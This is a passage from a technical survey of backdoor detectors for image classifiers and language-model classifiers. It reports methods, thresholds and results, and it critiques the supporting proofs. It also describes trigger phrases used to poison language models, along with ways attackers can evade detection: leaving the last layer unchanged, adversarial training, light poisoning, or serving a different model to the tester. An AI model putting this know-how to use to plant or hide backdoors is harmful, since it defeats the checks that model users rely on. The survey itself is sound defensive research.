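Some of the best results were for LIRA, an attack that learns an invisible trigger, which both scores detected with AUROCs between 0.979 and 1.000 on all four datasets. These results are less impressive than they look, because the LIRA models classified only 12.9% of clean traffic signs correctly, compared with 90.4% for clean models, and only 15.8% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 71.2%. A user would reject such models after a simple accuracy check, and damage this severe could distort the decision regions by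 itself. Leaving LIRA out lowers the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 to about 0.87 for both scores and hardly changes the averages for traffic signs.

Detection also depended on how much of the data the attacker had poisoned. Su and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10, and both scores improved as the rate rose. At 1%, some of the backdoors worked less well, which explains part of the lower scores. An attacker who needs only a moderately reliable trigger could still make detection harder by poisoning less data.

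### WaNet and Blended

Two well-known attacks outside the seven behave differently. In models backdoored with WaNet, which uses warping as its trigger, the clean images' areas are larger than in clean models, the opposite of what the area score assumes. Su and colleagues suspect that training on warped images acts as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies to make a model more robust.

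They point out that the area score still separates WaNet models from clean ones, but a defender who flags low scores would rate WaNet models as especially safe. Also flagging unusually high scores would catch them, at the risk of false alarms on clean models deliberately made robust. If every WaNet model scored above every clean one, the AUROC for this attack would be 0, and including it would lower the area score's CIFAR-10 average from 0.892 to 0.780.

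The entropy score fails to detect models backdoored with Blended, an attack that adds a faint pattern over the whole image. Su and colleagues suggest that a network has enough spare capacity to learn the pattern without creating a shortcut to the target. They add that pruning, which removes selected neurons, easily eliminates this backdoor. If they are right, Blended resembles the narrow strip in the two-feature example, where the backdoor works but the target's region barely grows.

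### Where the thresholds come from

Su and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with different architectures had similar scores, and they set one threshold for each dataset. The values differ greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Entropy threshold | Area threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.184 |
| German traffic signs | 2.040 | 0.134 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.194 | 0.040 |

A clean CIFAR-10 model with an entropy of 1.081 passes the CIFAR-10 threshold but would fail either of the other two. Before using the detector on a new task, a user would therefore have to train or find suitable clean and backdoored models for that task. This weakens the paper's claim that the method is "plug-and-play" and needs no training.

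Su and colleagues also tested the thresholds on PreActResNet-18 networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and backdoored models. They report accuracies of 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on traffic signs and 100% on CIFAR-100. The main experiments had used other networks for traffic signs and CIFAR-100, so the thresholds carried over reasonably well. The test may have been very small, because 93.75% is 15 out of 16. The accompanying maps show only backdoored models, and if the accuracy figures also cover only those, they don't measure false alarms. The public models are also less independent than they seem, because Su and colleagues had followed BackdoorBench's settings when training their own.

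Their experiment with unbalanced training data points to a possible problem with false alarms. They trained clean CIFAR-10 models on datasets in which some classes had far fewer examples than others, using a training method designed for such data:

| Largest class relative to smallest | Entropy | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.081 | 0.180 |
| 10 times | 1.074 | 0.203 |
| 50 times | 1.025 | 0.180 |
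| 100 times | 0.987 | 0.165 |

Su and colleagues conclude that imbalance doesn't affect the method. The entropies all stay above the threshold of 0.873, although the most unbalanced data moved the score almost halfway to it. But three of the four area scores, including the one for balanced data, are below the area threshold of 0.184, so a defender using that threshold would flag these clean models. The table comes from an earlier version of the paper than the threshold, so the settings may not match exactly. Even so, the area threshold seems very close to the scores of ordinary clean models.

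Other detectors have also had trouble with variation among clean models. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, BARBIE flagged 59% of 232 clean models. Yu and colleagues think the main reason may be that their clean models came from many different random seeds. Su and colleagues also varied the seeds, but in each dataset's main experiment they trained all the models with the same algorithm, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Their AUROCs therefore don't show how the scores would change for a clean model trained differently.

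Contest results suggest that detection is harder when the defender doesn't control the test models. Competitors in the Rayan AI Contest had to classify private image models as clean or backdoored, with at most one minute of computation for each. According to *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the second-place team's report, the winners reached 79% accuracy and the runners-up 78%. These accuracies are well below what detectors usually achieve on their developers' own models, though they aren't results for Model X-ray.

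### Attackers who know the method

The appendix to Model X-ray contains no test against an attacker who knows how the detector works. Such an attacker would try to break the assumption that a backdoor enlarges the target's region on planes through ordinary images. Blended already does this well enough to escape the entropy score, even though it was published in 2017, seven years before the detector, and so can't have been designed to evade it. A deliberate attempt could plausibly do better, but how much clean accuracy or attack success it would sacrifice is unknown.

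A defender who tests a remote service must also assume that the provider answers the grid queries with the same model it uses for customers. Most grid points look nothing like photographs, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and answer with a different model.

Most of the evidence for measuring label areas on planes still comes from Su and colleagues' own experiments with Model X-ray. Yu and colleagues later compared HTell, which also relies on the idea of an enlarged target region, with seven other methods, but not with Model X-ray.

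## Measuring margins and random responses class by class

Model X-ray needs clean images because it maps decision regions on planes through them. Other detectors use computed or random inputs instead and examine the classes one at a time. For each class, MM-BD searches for the input that the model assigns to that class by the largest margin. HTell feeds random vectors into the model's head and checks whether one class receives too much of the probability.

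### Searching for the largest margin

For each class c, Wang and colleagues look for the image x that gives c the largest lead over its closest rival:

r_c = max over x of [z_c(x) − max_{k≠c} z_k(x)]

The colour values of x must stay between 0 and 1, but the image doesn't have to show anything recognizable. The search starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to increase the margin. Because the search can stop at a local maximum, Wang and colleagues run it from 30 random images and keep the largest margin.

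They expect r_c to be much larger for the target class than for the others. Images in a class such as birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but a trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, so training can fit it very closely. This raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

They also give an argument for linear models. Suppose a model classifies every training image, including the poisoned ones, with a margin of at least τ. The trigger has to turn a deficit of at least τ into a lead of at least τ, so it adds at least 2τ to the target's lead over the source class. This makes the trigger a strong feature, but it doesn't prove that the target has the largest r_c, because an ordinary class's best input could also have a margin far above τ.

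Because MM-BD searches over whole images, it needs no clean images and no assumption about the trigger's form. It can also find source-specific backdoors, which trigger inversion may miss if most of its clean images come from classes that don't respond to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues detected 77% to 90% of backdoors with a single source class, depending on the trigger, and 90% to 100% of backdoors that worked on every other class.

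### Testing whether the largest margin is an outlier

To decide whether the largest r_c is suspicious, Wang and colleagues set it aside and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the other classes' values. They then compute a p-value:

p = 1 − H_0(r_max)^(K−1)

K is the number of classes, and H_0(r_max) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest value. The exponent is needed because the largest of several values tends to be high even by chance. The test flags the model if p is below 0.05 and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target. With ten classes, a value above 99% of the fitted distribution isn't enough to flag the model, because 0.99^9 is 0.914 and p is 0.086. A value above 99.9% gives p = 0.009.

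In theory, this threshold flags 5% of clean models. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 11.3% of them, along with 91.3% of the backdoored ones. Nine values are very few for fitting a distribution, and leaving out the largest makes it look more unusual than it is, even in a clean model. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the true positive rate to 82.3%.

A class can also have an unusually large margin because it has far more training examples than the others. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance in clean models but flagged the models when the imbalance was severe. It was also less accurate on classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, missing three of ten backdoored models and flagging two of ten clean ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud classifiers already respond to some universal patterns as if they were triggers.

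The outlier test works poorly when there are several targets. Each additional target adds another large value to the group meant to represent ordinary classes, which widens the fitted distribution. An all-to-all backdoor leaves no ordinary classes. Wang and colleagues trained ten such models on CIFAR-10 and found that their margins were still clearly larger than those of clean models. For false positive rates up to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. But using this difference requires a threshold set using clean models, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

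MM-BD also assumes that the attacker hasn't controlled the size of the margins. In a test where the attacker had full control of training, one model kept 88.75% accuracy and a 96.04% attack success rate, yet MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34. One pass through the data took 642 minutes with the attacker's extra training, compared with 35 minutes for all of normal training.

### Feeding random vectors to the head

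MM-BD runs a separate search for every class, which took 27 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and over eight minutes on TinyImageNet. HTell, by Yu and colleagues, avoids the search by sending a batch of random feature vectors, called probes, through the model's head once.

In the earlier two-feature example, this means picking random points in the square. An unusually large share of them would fall in the target's region with the slanted boundary, but the share would barely rise with the narrow strip. HTell therefore depends on the backdoor enlarging the target's region in feature space.

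The probes should cover the range of values the head normally receives. Yu and colleagues estimate this range by passing 32 images of random noise through the backbone. If the activations are never negative, they draw each feature uniformly between 0 and 1. If some are negative, they draw from a Gaussian centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest activation. SqueezeNet, a small network with an unusual head, gets Gaussian probes even though its activations are never negative.

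The head turns probe n into a probability p_{n,i} for each class i. HTell then gives each class one of two scores:

mean_i = (1/N) Σ p_{n,i}

norm_i = √(Σ p_{n,i}²)

Both sums run over the N probes. The norm gives more weight to a class that has a high probability on some of them. If a class has a probability of 0.5 on each of four probes, its mean is 0.5 and its norm is 1. If it has a probability of 1 on two probes and 0 on the other two, the mean is still 0.5 but the norm is 1.41. Yu and colleagues use the norm for PreActResNet-18 and the mean for most other networks. If the highest class score exceeds a threshold, they flag the model and name that class as the target.

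With a linear head, the average logit of class i over uniform probes is half the sum of its weights, plus its bias, because each feature averages 0.5. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so adding 0.01 to each of the target class's weights raises its average logit by 2.56, which multiplies its odds against any other class by about 13. Gaussian probes average zero in every feature, so the average logit is just the bias. Larger weights then widen the spread of logits, so the class wins strongly on some probes and loses on others.

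The choice of probes has a large effect on detection. For ResNet-18, uniform probes gave a true positive rate of 99.1% and a false positive rate of 1.1%, while Gaussian probes gave 81.3% and 8.2%. For PreActResNet-18, Gaussian probes did better, at 98.1% and 1.1%, compared with 57.1% and 9.1% for uniform probes.

### How much calibration HTell needs

HTell achieved its 99.03% true positive rate and 2.11% false positive rate while taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics card. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, it took 83 milliseconds on a smaller set of models.

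Yu and colleagues needed their 570 reference models to choose the probe distribution, score and threshold for each architecture, although they call the method data-free. One threshold can't work for every task. In an experiment on classifiers built on pretrained encoders, the threshold for the mean was 0.179 for house numbers (ten classes) and 0.081 for traffic signs (43 classes). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that finding settings for new architectures is difficult.

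A model repository may not need a threshold if it ranks its models and inspects the most suspicious first. Yu and colleagues mixed 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 100 clean ones for each of four architectures. The average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, ranged from 91% to 100%.

Most of the test models had a poisoning rate of 10%. At 1%, HTell detected 14 of 16 backdoored ResNet-18 models, all 16 ResNet-34 models and 13 of 16 ResNet-50 models. The misses suggest that light poisoning can leave a weaker signal in the head, but 16 models per architecture is a small sample.

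For all-to-all backdoors, Yu and colleagues compare a model's whole list of class scores with the average list from clean models, and flag the model if the two differ too much. This variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. It can't identify the targets, and it needs clean models of the same kind for comparison. Yu and colleagues also use it for clean-label backdoors.

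HTell's main weakness is that it assumes a backdoor changes the head. If the head is identical to a clean model's, it responds to random vectors exactly as the clean model's head does, even if the backbone maps every triggered image into the target class's region. In tests of this case, HTell detected only 10.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of backdoored traffic-sign models. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the attack success rate rose slightly.

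Yu and colleagues then moved the probes back to the last block of the backbone and detected 92.1% and 89.3% of these models. They don't report how many clean models this version flagged, so the improvement may have come with more false alarms. An attacker could presumably also leave that block unchanged and place the backdoor earlier in the network.

### When the last layer's weights are enough

For a linear head, HTell's scores depend only on the weights, the biases and the distribution of the probes. A defender could therefore skip the probes and inspect the weights and biases directly. DFBScanner, the detector in the companion paper *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, does this.

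DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from that class's last-layer parameters. They include the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how much the vector's direction differs from those of other classes. DFBScanner averages a selection of these statistics into one score per class, then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity is low, it flags the model as backdoored and the class with the highest score as the suspected target.

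On 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner had a true positive rate of 97.22% and a false positive rate of 4.19%. The 0.95% false positive rate in the abstract comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models. Detection takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. These results also depend on calibration, because the statistics, the clean average and the threshold came from separate reference models.

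A single statistic is sometimes enough. DQ, an earlier detector, checks only for a high average weight. In a test of patch triggers, it detected all 72 backdoored GoogLeNet models but none of the 72 PreActResNet-18 models. For backdoors planted by flipping a few bits in the stored parameters, the length of the weight vector alone identified the target, but the average weight did not.

The best single statistic identified the target class in 94.3% of traffic-sign models and 89.3% of TinyImageNet models, but in only 67.3% of CIFAR-10 models. Even combined, the statistics detected only 66% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models with CNN6, a small network, and 80% with VGG-16. Both networks end in several fully connected layers, and the paper suggests that the backdoor's effect is spread across them. But detection rates for the same networks were above 96% on traffic signs, so the number of layers can't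 fully explain the lower rates on CIFAR-10.

Weights alone are therefore most useful when the network ends in one linear layer, the backdoor has changed that layer, and clean models with the same architecture and task are available for comparison. When the last layer was the same as a clean model's, DFBScanner detected 11.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of backdoored traffic-sign models. In this test, clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9. Yu and colleagues measured smaller losses when the whole head stayed unchanged, so it is unclear how much accuracy and attack success an attacker loses by evading detection this way.

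### Discounting a class's ordinary features

Some classes have large margins simply because they are easy to recognise. A stop sign class, for example, might have a larger margin than another class with a weak backdoor. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) try to remove this effect by searching for inputs that favour a class without using the features of its genuine images.

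Suppose a linear model has three features. An easy class has the weights (5, 0, 0), and its images vary only in the first feature. The target class has the weights (0, 3, 2), where the 3 comes from its genuine images and the 2 from the trigger. Among input vectors of length 1, the highest possible logit is 5 for the easy class and √13, or about 3.6, for the target, so the easy class wrongly stands out. If each vector must also be at right angles to the genuine images of the class being tested, the easy class's highest logit falls to 0, while the target's is still 2.

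Yang and colleagues prove this result for linear models in which each class's weights are a sum of its own training examples with non-negative coefficients. Real training also subtracts examples of other classes, so ordinary classes wouldn't fall exactly to zero. And with thousands of varied images, a class might use every available direction, leaving nothing to search. The practical version therefore replaces the strict requirement with a penalty:

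maximise [margin of class c at x] − λ C_c(x)

C_c(x) is the average cosine similarity between the features of x and those of ten clean images of class c, with negative values counted as zero. Before the comparison, a learned mask picks out the features that the head needs to recognise the class. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class and one target class, using about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. The table shows how often each version flagged a backdoored model and identified the correct target class.

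| Trigger | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
| Single pixel | 3% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 2% | 52% | 84% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 3% | 10% | 48% |
| Reduced colour depth | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 5% | 0% | 20% |

The false positive rate fell from 14% to 4%. Each figure comes from only ten models, which Yang and colleagues tested five times with different random starts, so small differences mean little. The penalty clearly helps, but in the last three rows the method still misses most of the lightly poisoned models with complex triggers. The method also needs clean images of every class, which MM-BD does not.

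### Language models used as classifiers

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that answer a question about a text with one of a fixed set of words, such as "positive" or "negative". The trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt. Ordinary features are a much bigger problem here, because adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes even a clean model towards "positive".

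In one example, a small model, Flan-T5-small, was trained on film reviews, with 0.5% of the negative ones poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously". About 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) were then tested as possible triggers and ranked by the average margin they gave to "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" filled the top of the list, while "seriously" came 830th.

Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on how each candidate z changes the model's internal features φ:

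C_t(z) = average of cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x') − φ(x))

Here x is a text from another class, x + z is the same text with the candidate added, and x' is a genuine text of class t. The penalty is high if the candidate moves a text in the direction of genuine target-class texts. "Effective" has a margin of −0.241 and a penalty of 0.327, while "seriously" has −0.798 and 0.100. With λ = 50, their totals are about −16.6 and −5.8, so "seriously" rises to second place overall and "Effective" drops to 2,354th.

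One version of the detector searches for longer triggers by adding one token at a time and keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. Li and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of language model and task, with two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the meaningless token "mb". In 47 of 48 test groups, it detected at least 8 of the 10 backdoored models, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models. It also recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in each group of ten models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". Without the penalty, the same search detected at most 3 of 10 backdoored models in any group and flagged nearly every clean model.

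This search took 1,400 minutes for one model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version searches over the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It took 20 minutes, but it detected slightly fewer backdoors and can't recover the trigger's wording.

Li and colleagues choose λ without outside reference models. They make copies of the suspect model, fine-tune some on clean data and plant a known backdoor in others, then look for settings that separate the two groups. If the suspect model already has a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning, the supposedly clean copies have it too. Counting alarms on those copies as errors could lead them to choose settings that miss the original backdoor.

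The penalty assumes that a trigger's features differ from those of the target class. Both versions detected most models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither detected any of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, that backdoor was less precise. Twenty other positive words also triggered it, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". ONION, a filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts, caught both trigger words and lowered clean accuracy by 4%. The detector can't yet handle models that write free text, because it needs a fixed list of answers to compute a margin.

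## Measuring how easily inputs are pushed across the boundary

Pasting the trigger onto an image moves the image into the target class's region. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for similar changes by computing a small change that moves an ordinary image into a chosen class. But the same computation also succeeds on clean models, where it produces ordinary adversarial examples. A detector therefore has to measure a property of the crossing that differs between backdoored and clean models.

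### Estimating a gradient from labels

AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, measures the concentration of the smallest change that moves an input into a given class. A patch trigger occupies few pixels, so the smallest change that leads to the backdoor's target class should also lie mostly in a few pixels. For other classes, the change should spread over the image.

To compute the change, a defender would normally follow the gradient of the class's probability. AEVA has access only to hard labels, which most small changes leave as they were. It therefore first moves the image x to the boundary by mixing it with a genuine image x_t of the class under test:

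x ← (1 − α)x + αx_t

A binary search finds the α at which the label changes. AEVA then adds small random changes u_i to this mixed image and estimates the gradient from the resulting labels:

g = (1/N) Σ S_i u_i

S_i is 1 if the altered image gets the label of the class under test and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose an image has two pixels, and changes of (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce that label while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) don't. The estimate is (1, 0), so only the first pixel matters at this point on the boundary. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples for the estimate and subtract the average of the S_i from each S_i to reduce noise.

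With these estimates, AEVA searches for a change μ that moves the image into the class while keeping the sum of its absolute values small. It then computes the adversarial peak:

peak = max |μ_j| / Σ |μ_j|

The peak is 0.01 when 100 pixels change by the same amount, and 0.5 when one pixel accounts for half of the total change.

### The link to trigger search

Trigger inversion, the subject of the next section, searches for a mask m and a pattern p, with a penalty for large masks. That search is hard when the model returns only labels. Guo and colleagues argue that AEVA's simpler search is a reasonable substitute because its objective is an upper bound on trigger inversion's.

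Write μ = m ⊙ p for the visible part of the patch. The triggered image is then x + μ − m ⊙ x. The last term removes the pixels under the patch, and it is the only difference between pasting a patch and adding one. If the loss changes by at most C per unit change in any pixel, dropping this term changes the loss by at most C times the number of pixels in the mask, because no pixel value exceeds 1. Therefore

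average loss with the patch pasted ≤ average loss at x + μ, plus C‖μ‖₀

where ‖μ‖₀ is the number of pixels that μ changes. If a defender finds a sparse μ that makes the right side small, a patch that works about as well must exist.

The algorithm differs from this argument in two ways. First, AEVA minimises the sum of absolute pixel changes, because minimising the number of changed pixels is computationally hard. The objective is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, since changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each gives a count of 100 but a sum of only 1. Second, the argument assumes one μ for all images, as with a real trigger, whereas the published algorithm computes a separate μ for each image. Because of these differences, the bound motivates the method but doesn't prove that it finds triggers.

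Guo and colleagues also prove two results about where μ concentrates. In a linear model trained with squared error, the share of μ outside the trigger's pixels tends to zero as the number of poisoned examples grows and the number of clean examples stays fixed. Almost the whole training set is poisoned in this limit, compared with about 10% in their experiments.

The other result is for kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples. The expected change to pixels outside the trigger tends to zero, but positive and negative changes can cancel in an expectation. In one case of the proof, each of these pixels moves to its average value over the dataset, which could be a large change for an individual image.

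### How many images the test needs

Guo and colleagues tested how often the peak reveals a backdoor by sampling 1,000 changes for target and non-target labels, using a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10. About 47% of the target label's peaks were no higher than the highest peak for the other labels. The researchers attribute this to some images being naturally easy to move into the target's region without the trigger.

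A single image therefore misses the backdoor with a probability of 0.47. Guo and colleagues' solution is to test several images and keep the largest peak. If the results are independent, all six of six images miss with a probability of

0.47⁶ ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. But the images all pass through the same model, and some models may hide the trigger better than others. Suppose the peak is low for every image in 20% of backdoored models, and each image misses with a probability of 0.34 in the rest. A single image still misses 47% of the time overall, but six images miss about 20% of the time. More images can't reduce that figure below 20%.

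For each class under test, the full algorithm takes 40 images from every other class, finds the largest peak in each group, and adds these peaks together. It then compares the totals across classes using the MAD and flags any class with an outlier score above 4. Guo and colleagues chose this cut-off using a separate set of clean and backdoored models.

The AEVA evaluation used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. AEVA's result on a backdoored model counted as correct only if it identified the target class and no other.

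| Dataset | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

AEVA therefore failed on 20 of the 240 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and on 8 models from each of the other datasets. These failure rates of 3% to 8% are good for a method that uses only labels, but they are higher than the 1% calculated above, even though AEVA used far more than six images per class.

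### Large triggers and several targets

Larger triggers spread the change over more pixels and lower the peak. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, AEVA's accuracy was at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, which is under 5% of the image. It couldn't identify the target for larger triggers. A trigger doesn't have to be compact to be detected, since AEVA found the target in all ten models with triggers made of scattered pixels.

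Several triggers for the same target have a similar effect to one large trigger. Detection accuracy on TinyImageNet was 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. Guo and colleagues raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%, respectively, by replacing the single largest value with the sum of the five largest, without affecting the results for clean models.

Backdoors with several target classes cause a different problem, because the MAD test relies on most classes being ordinary. On CIFAR-10, AEVA was at least 78.3% accurate with one or two targets but did worse with three or more. Guo and colleagues consider attacks with large triggers or many targets less practical, since large triggers are visible and many targets reduce clean accuracy. Their own results suggest that this reduction can be modest, as planting more than 14 targets on TinyImageNet reduced accuracy by around 3 percentage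 points.

AEVA also isn't designed for faint patterns that cover the whole image. Guo and colleagues argue that these backdoors are easy to notice by adding weak random noise to clean images. When they did this, a model with such a backdoor classified 67.8% of the images as the target label, while a clean model misclassified only 0.2%. This result fits poorly with Su and colleagues' suggestion that Blended, a trigger of the same general kind, creates no shortcut to the target. The effect's strength may depend on the pattern and on how the attacker trains the model.

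### Raising confidence in unfamiliar images

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called TRODO. Unlike AEVA, which starts from images that the model should recognise, TRODO starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes. It measures how easily a small change can make the model classify such an image confidently.

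The TRODO paper argues that backdoor training leaves "blind spots", regions far from the training data where the model is confident without good reason. In a preliminary test, adding known triggers to unfamiliar images, including random noise, made backdoored models much more confident. TRODO tries to produce the same rise in confidence without the trigger.

If the defender has some clean images, TRODO distorts them with rotations, elastic warping and pasted fragments until they no longer show a recognisable member of any class. A version called TRODO-Zero applies the same distortions to images from TinyImageNet, so it needs no images from the model's own task. Let c_f(x) be the highest class probability that model f gives to image x. For each distorted image x_i, ten steps of gradient ascent find a nearby image x_i* with higher confidence. The detector's score, or signature, is the average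 increase:

S(f) = (1/N) Σ [c_f(x_i*) − c_f(x_i)]

If the model's confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.85 on one image and from 0.25 to 0.65 on another, S is the average rise, 0.55. TRODO needs the model's weights. It doesn't test each class separately, so it can work on all-to-all backdoors, but it doesn't identify a target class.

### Setting the budget and the threshold

The score depends on how far the search may move each image. With a large enough budget, any model becomes confident. Mirzaei and colleagues set the budget ε using a surrogate g, a clean model with the same architecture. It is the size of the smallest change δ that satisfies

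average of c_g(x + δ) ≥ 0.5

They assume that a model with k classes starts with a confidence of about 1/k on unfamiliar images. For ten classes, the surrogate's score should then be about 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Mirzaei and colleagues set the threshold τ from the surrogate's scores on individual images. They convert each score S_i to −log(1 − S_i), fit a normal distribution to the results and choose τ so that the largest of 50 draws has a 95% chance of staying below it. This puts τ at about the 99.9th percentile, because 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95. For a ResNet-18 calibrated on TinyImageNet, τ is 1.15, which corresponds to an average increase in confidence of 0.68. The published pseudocode compares τ with the unconverted score, which can't exceed 1, so an implementation must convert the score first.

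This threshold reflects how much the images differ within one clean model, so it doesn't account for differences between clean models. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that each new architecture needs its own surrogate and calibration, which can take considerable time. TRODO-Zero needs no clean images from the original task, but it therefore still needs data and a trained model.

### What the theorems cover

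Mirzaei and colleagues support the method with two theorems about adversarial risk, the average amount by which a change of length α or less can raise a function h. For small α, it is approximately

R = α · average of ‖∇h(x)‖

The first theorem concerns inputs whose distribution matches the training distribution, except that the averages of products of k input values each shift by s. The risk on these inputs is at least α(A|s| − B), where A and B depend on the model. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore be easier to push across the boundary than familiar ones. The theorem applies to any sufficiently smooth function, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so it can't explain a difference between clean and backdoored models. Strictly, it doesn't cover networks with ReLU activations, such as the ResNet-18 in the paper's experiments.

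The second theorem does involve a backdoor. The model is trained with squared error on n clean examples, whose labels follow a linear rule exactly, and m poisoned examples, which have a trigger vector t added and a fixed target value. It is either linear or a linear approximation of a two-layer network. Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that the risk grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖, so more poisoning or a stronger trigger should make the model easier to push.

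For strong triggers, this conclusion is wrong even in the linear case. Take a feature that has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images and no relation to their labels. The attacker adds t to it, uses a target value of 1 and supplies one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Least squares then gives the feature a weight of

0.1t / (1.1 + 0.1t²)

The weight rises from 0.083 at t = 1 to 0.15 at t = 3, then falls to 0.09 at t = 10 and 0.033 at t = 30. The formula by Flynn and colleagues rises and falls in the same way for triggers of different strengths. The proof multiplies a lower bound on the size of a matrix by a lower bound on the size of a vector, which is an error because this matrix shrinks vectors that point along the trigger. The theorem's intuition holds for weak triggers, and the evidence for TRODO on real networks comes from experiments.

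### Adversarially trained backdoors

Adversarial training adds small worst-case changes to the training images so that the model learns to keep their labels stable. An attacker who trains a backdoored model this way can weaken detectors that look for short paths from ordinary images. But the training covers only images from the model's own classes, so unfamiliar images may remain easy to push across the boundary. In results that Mirzaei and colleagues cite, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images by its confidence with an AUROC of 0.735, which fell to 0.174 after small adversarial changes to both kinds of image.

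Clean models with adversarial training share this weakness, so TRODO still depends on inputs being easier to push across the boundary in backdoored models. Mirzaei and colleagues tested this with five image datasets and eight attacks. For each dataset and type of backdoor, they used 160 backdoored and 160 clean ResNet-18 models, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of models that TRODO classified correctly, averaged over the datasets.

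| Backdoor | Training | With clean images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | ordinary | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| All-to-one | adversarial | 87.3% | 77.0% |
| All-to-all | ordinary | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| All-to-all | adversarial | 86.1% | 78.8% |

Adversarial training lowered TRODO's detection accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. The training was fairly mild, though, changing each colour value by at most 2/255, compared with 8/255 in the results the paper cites. Light poisoning also had little effect, with accuracy of 88.8% on ordinary all-to-one models at a poisoning rate of 1%. Accuracy on all-to-all backdoors fell to 75.9% when the attacker trained the model to hide the confidence gap that TRODO measures.

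The choice of settings mattered more. Mirzaei and colleagues varied the confidence level that determines the budget, which is 0.5 by default. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.0% at 0.5, 81.0% at 0.6 and 87.5% at 0.7. The default was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets. This uneven pattern suggests the headline figures partly reflect a favourable setting. Accuracy also depended on the source of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 96.8% with STL-10, a set of similar photographs, but 78.7% with Fashion-MNIST.

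On models from the TrojAI programme, detection accuracy ranged from 86.2% in the earliest round to 61.3% in round 11, the latest tested. The TrojAI organisers made the models and attacks more complex over time, so the lower figure may better indicate how well detection works on unfamiliar attacks.

### Changing the weights instead of the image

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the network's weights rather than the images. It searches for small changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean images, then checks whether the misclassified images tend to get the same label. If part of the network is devoted to the backdoor, changing that part's weights could activate the backdoor without a trigger.

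BAN scales each neuron's weights w and bias b separately. With h as the neuron's inputs and σ as its activation function, the output becomes

σ((1 + δ) w · h + (1 + ξ) b)

Gradient ascent sets δ and ξ for every neuron to maximise the loss. It can scale each weight and bias by up to 30% on CIFAR-10 and up to 10% on ImageNet200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Xu and colleagues expect the errors to spread across classes in a clean model.

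The results varied considerably when they repeated the search from different random starts, so they added a step to isolate the backdoor's features. Let h be the features entering the last layer and m a mask with values between 0 and 1. BAN chooses m to minimise

L(m ⊙ h) − L((1 − m) ⊙ h) + λ Σ m_j

where L is the classification loss. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and those it removes should classify them badly. BAN then perturbs the weights and feeds only the removed features to the last layer. If most images receive the same label, it flags the model.

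In a test after these steps, a small four-layer backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class. A clean network assigned 419 of them to that class, close to the 500 that an even spread over ten classes would give.

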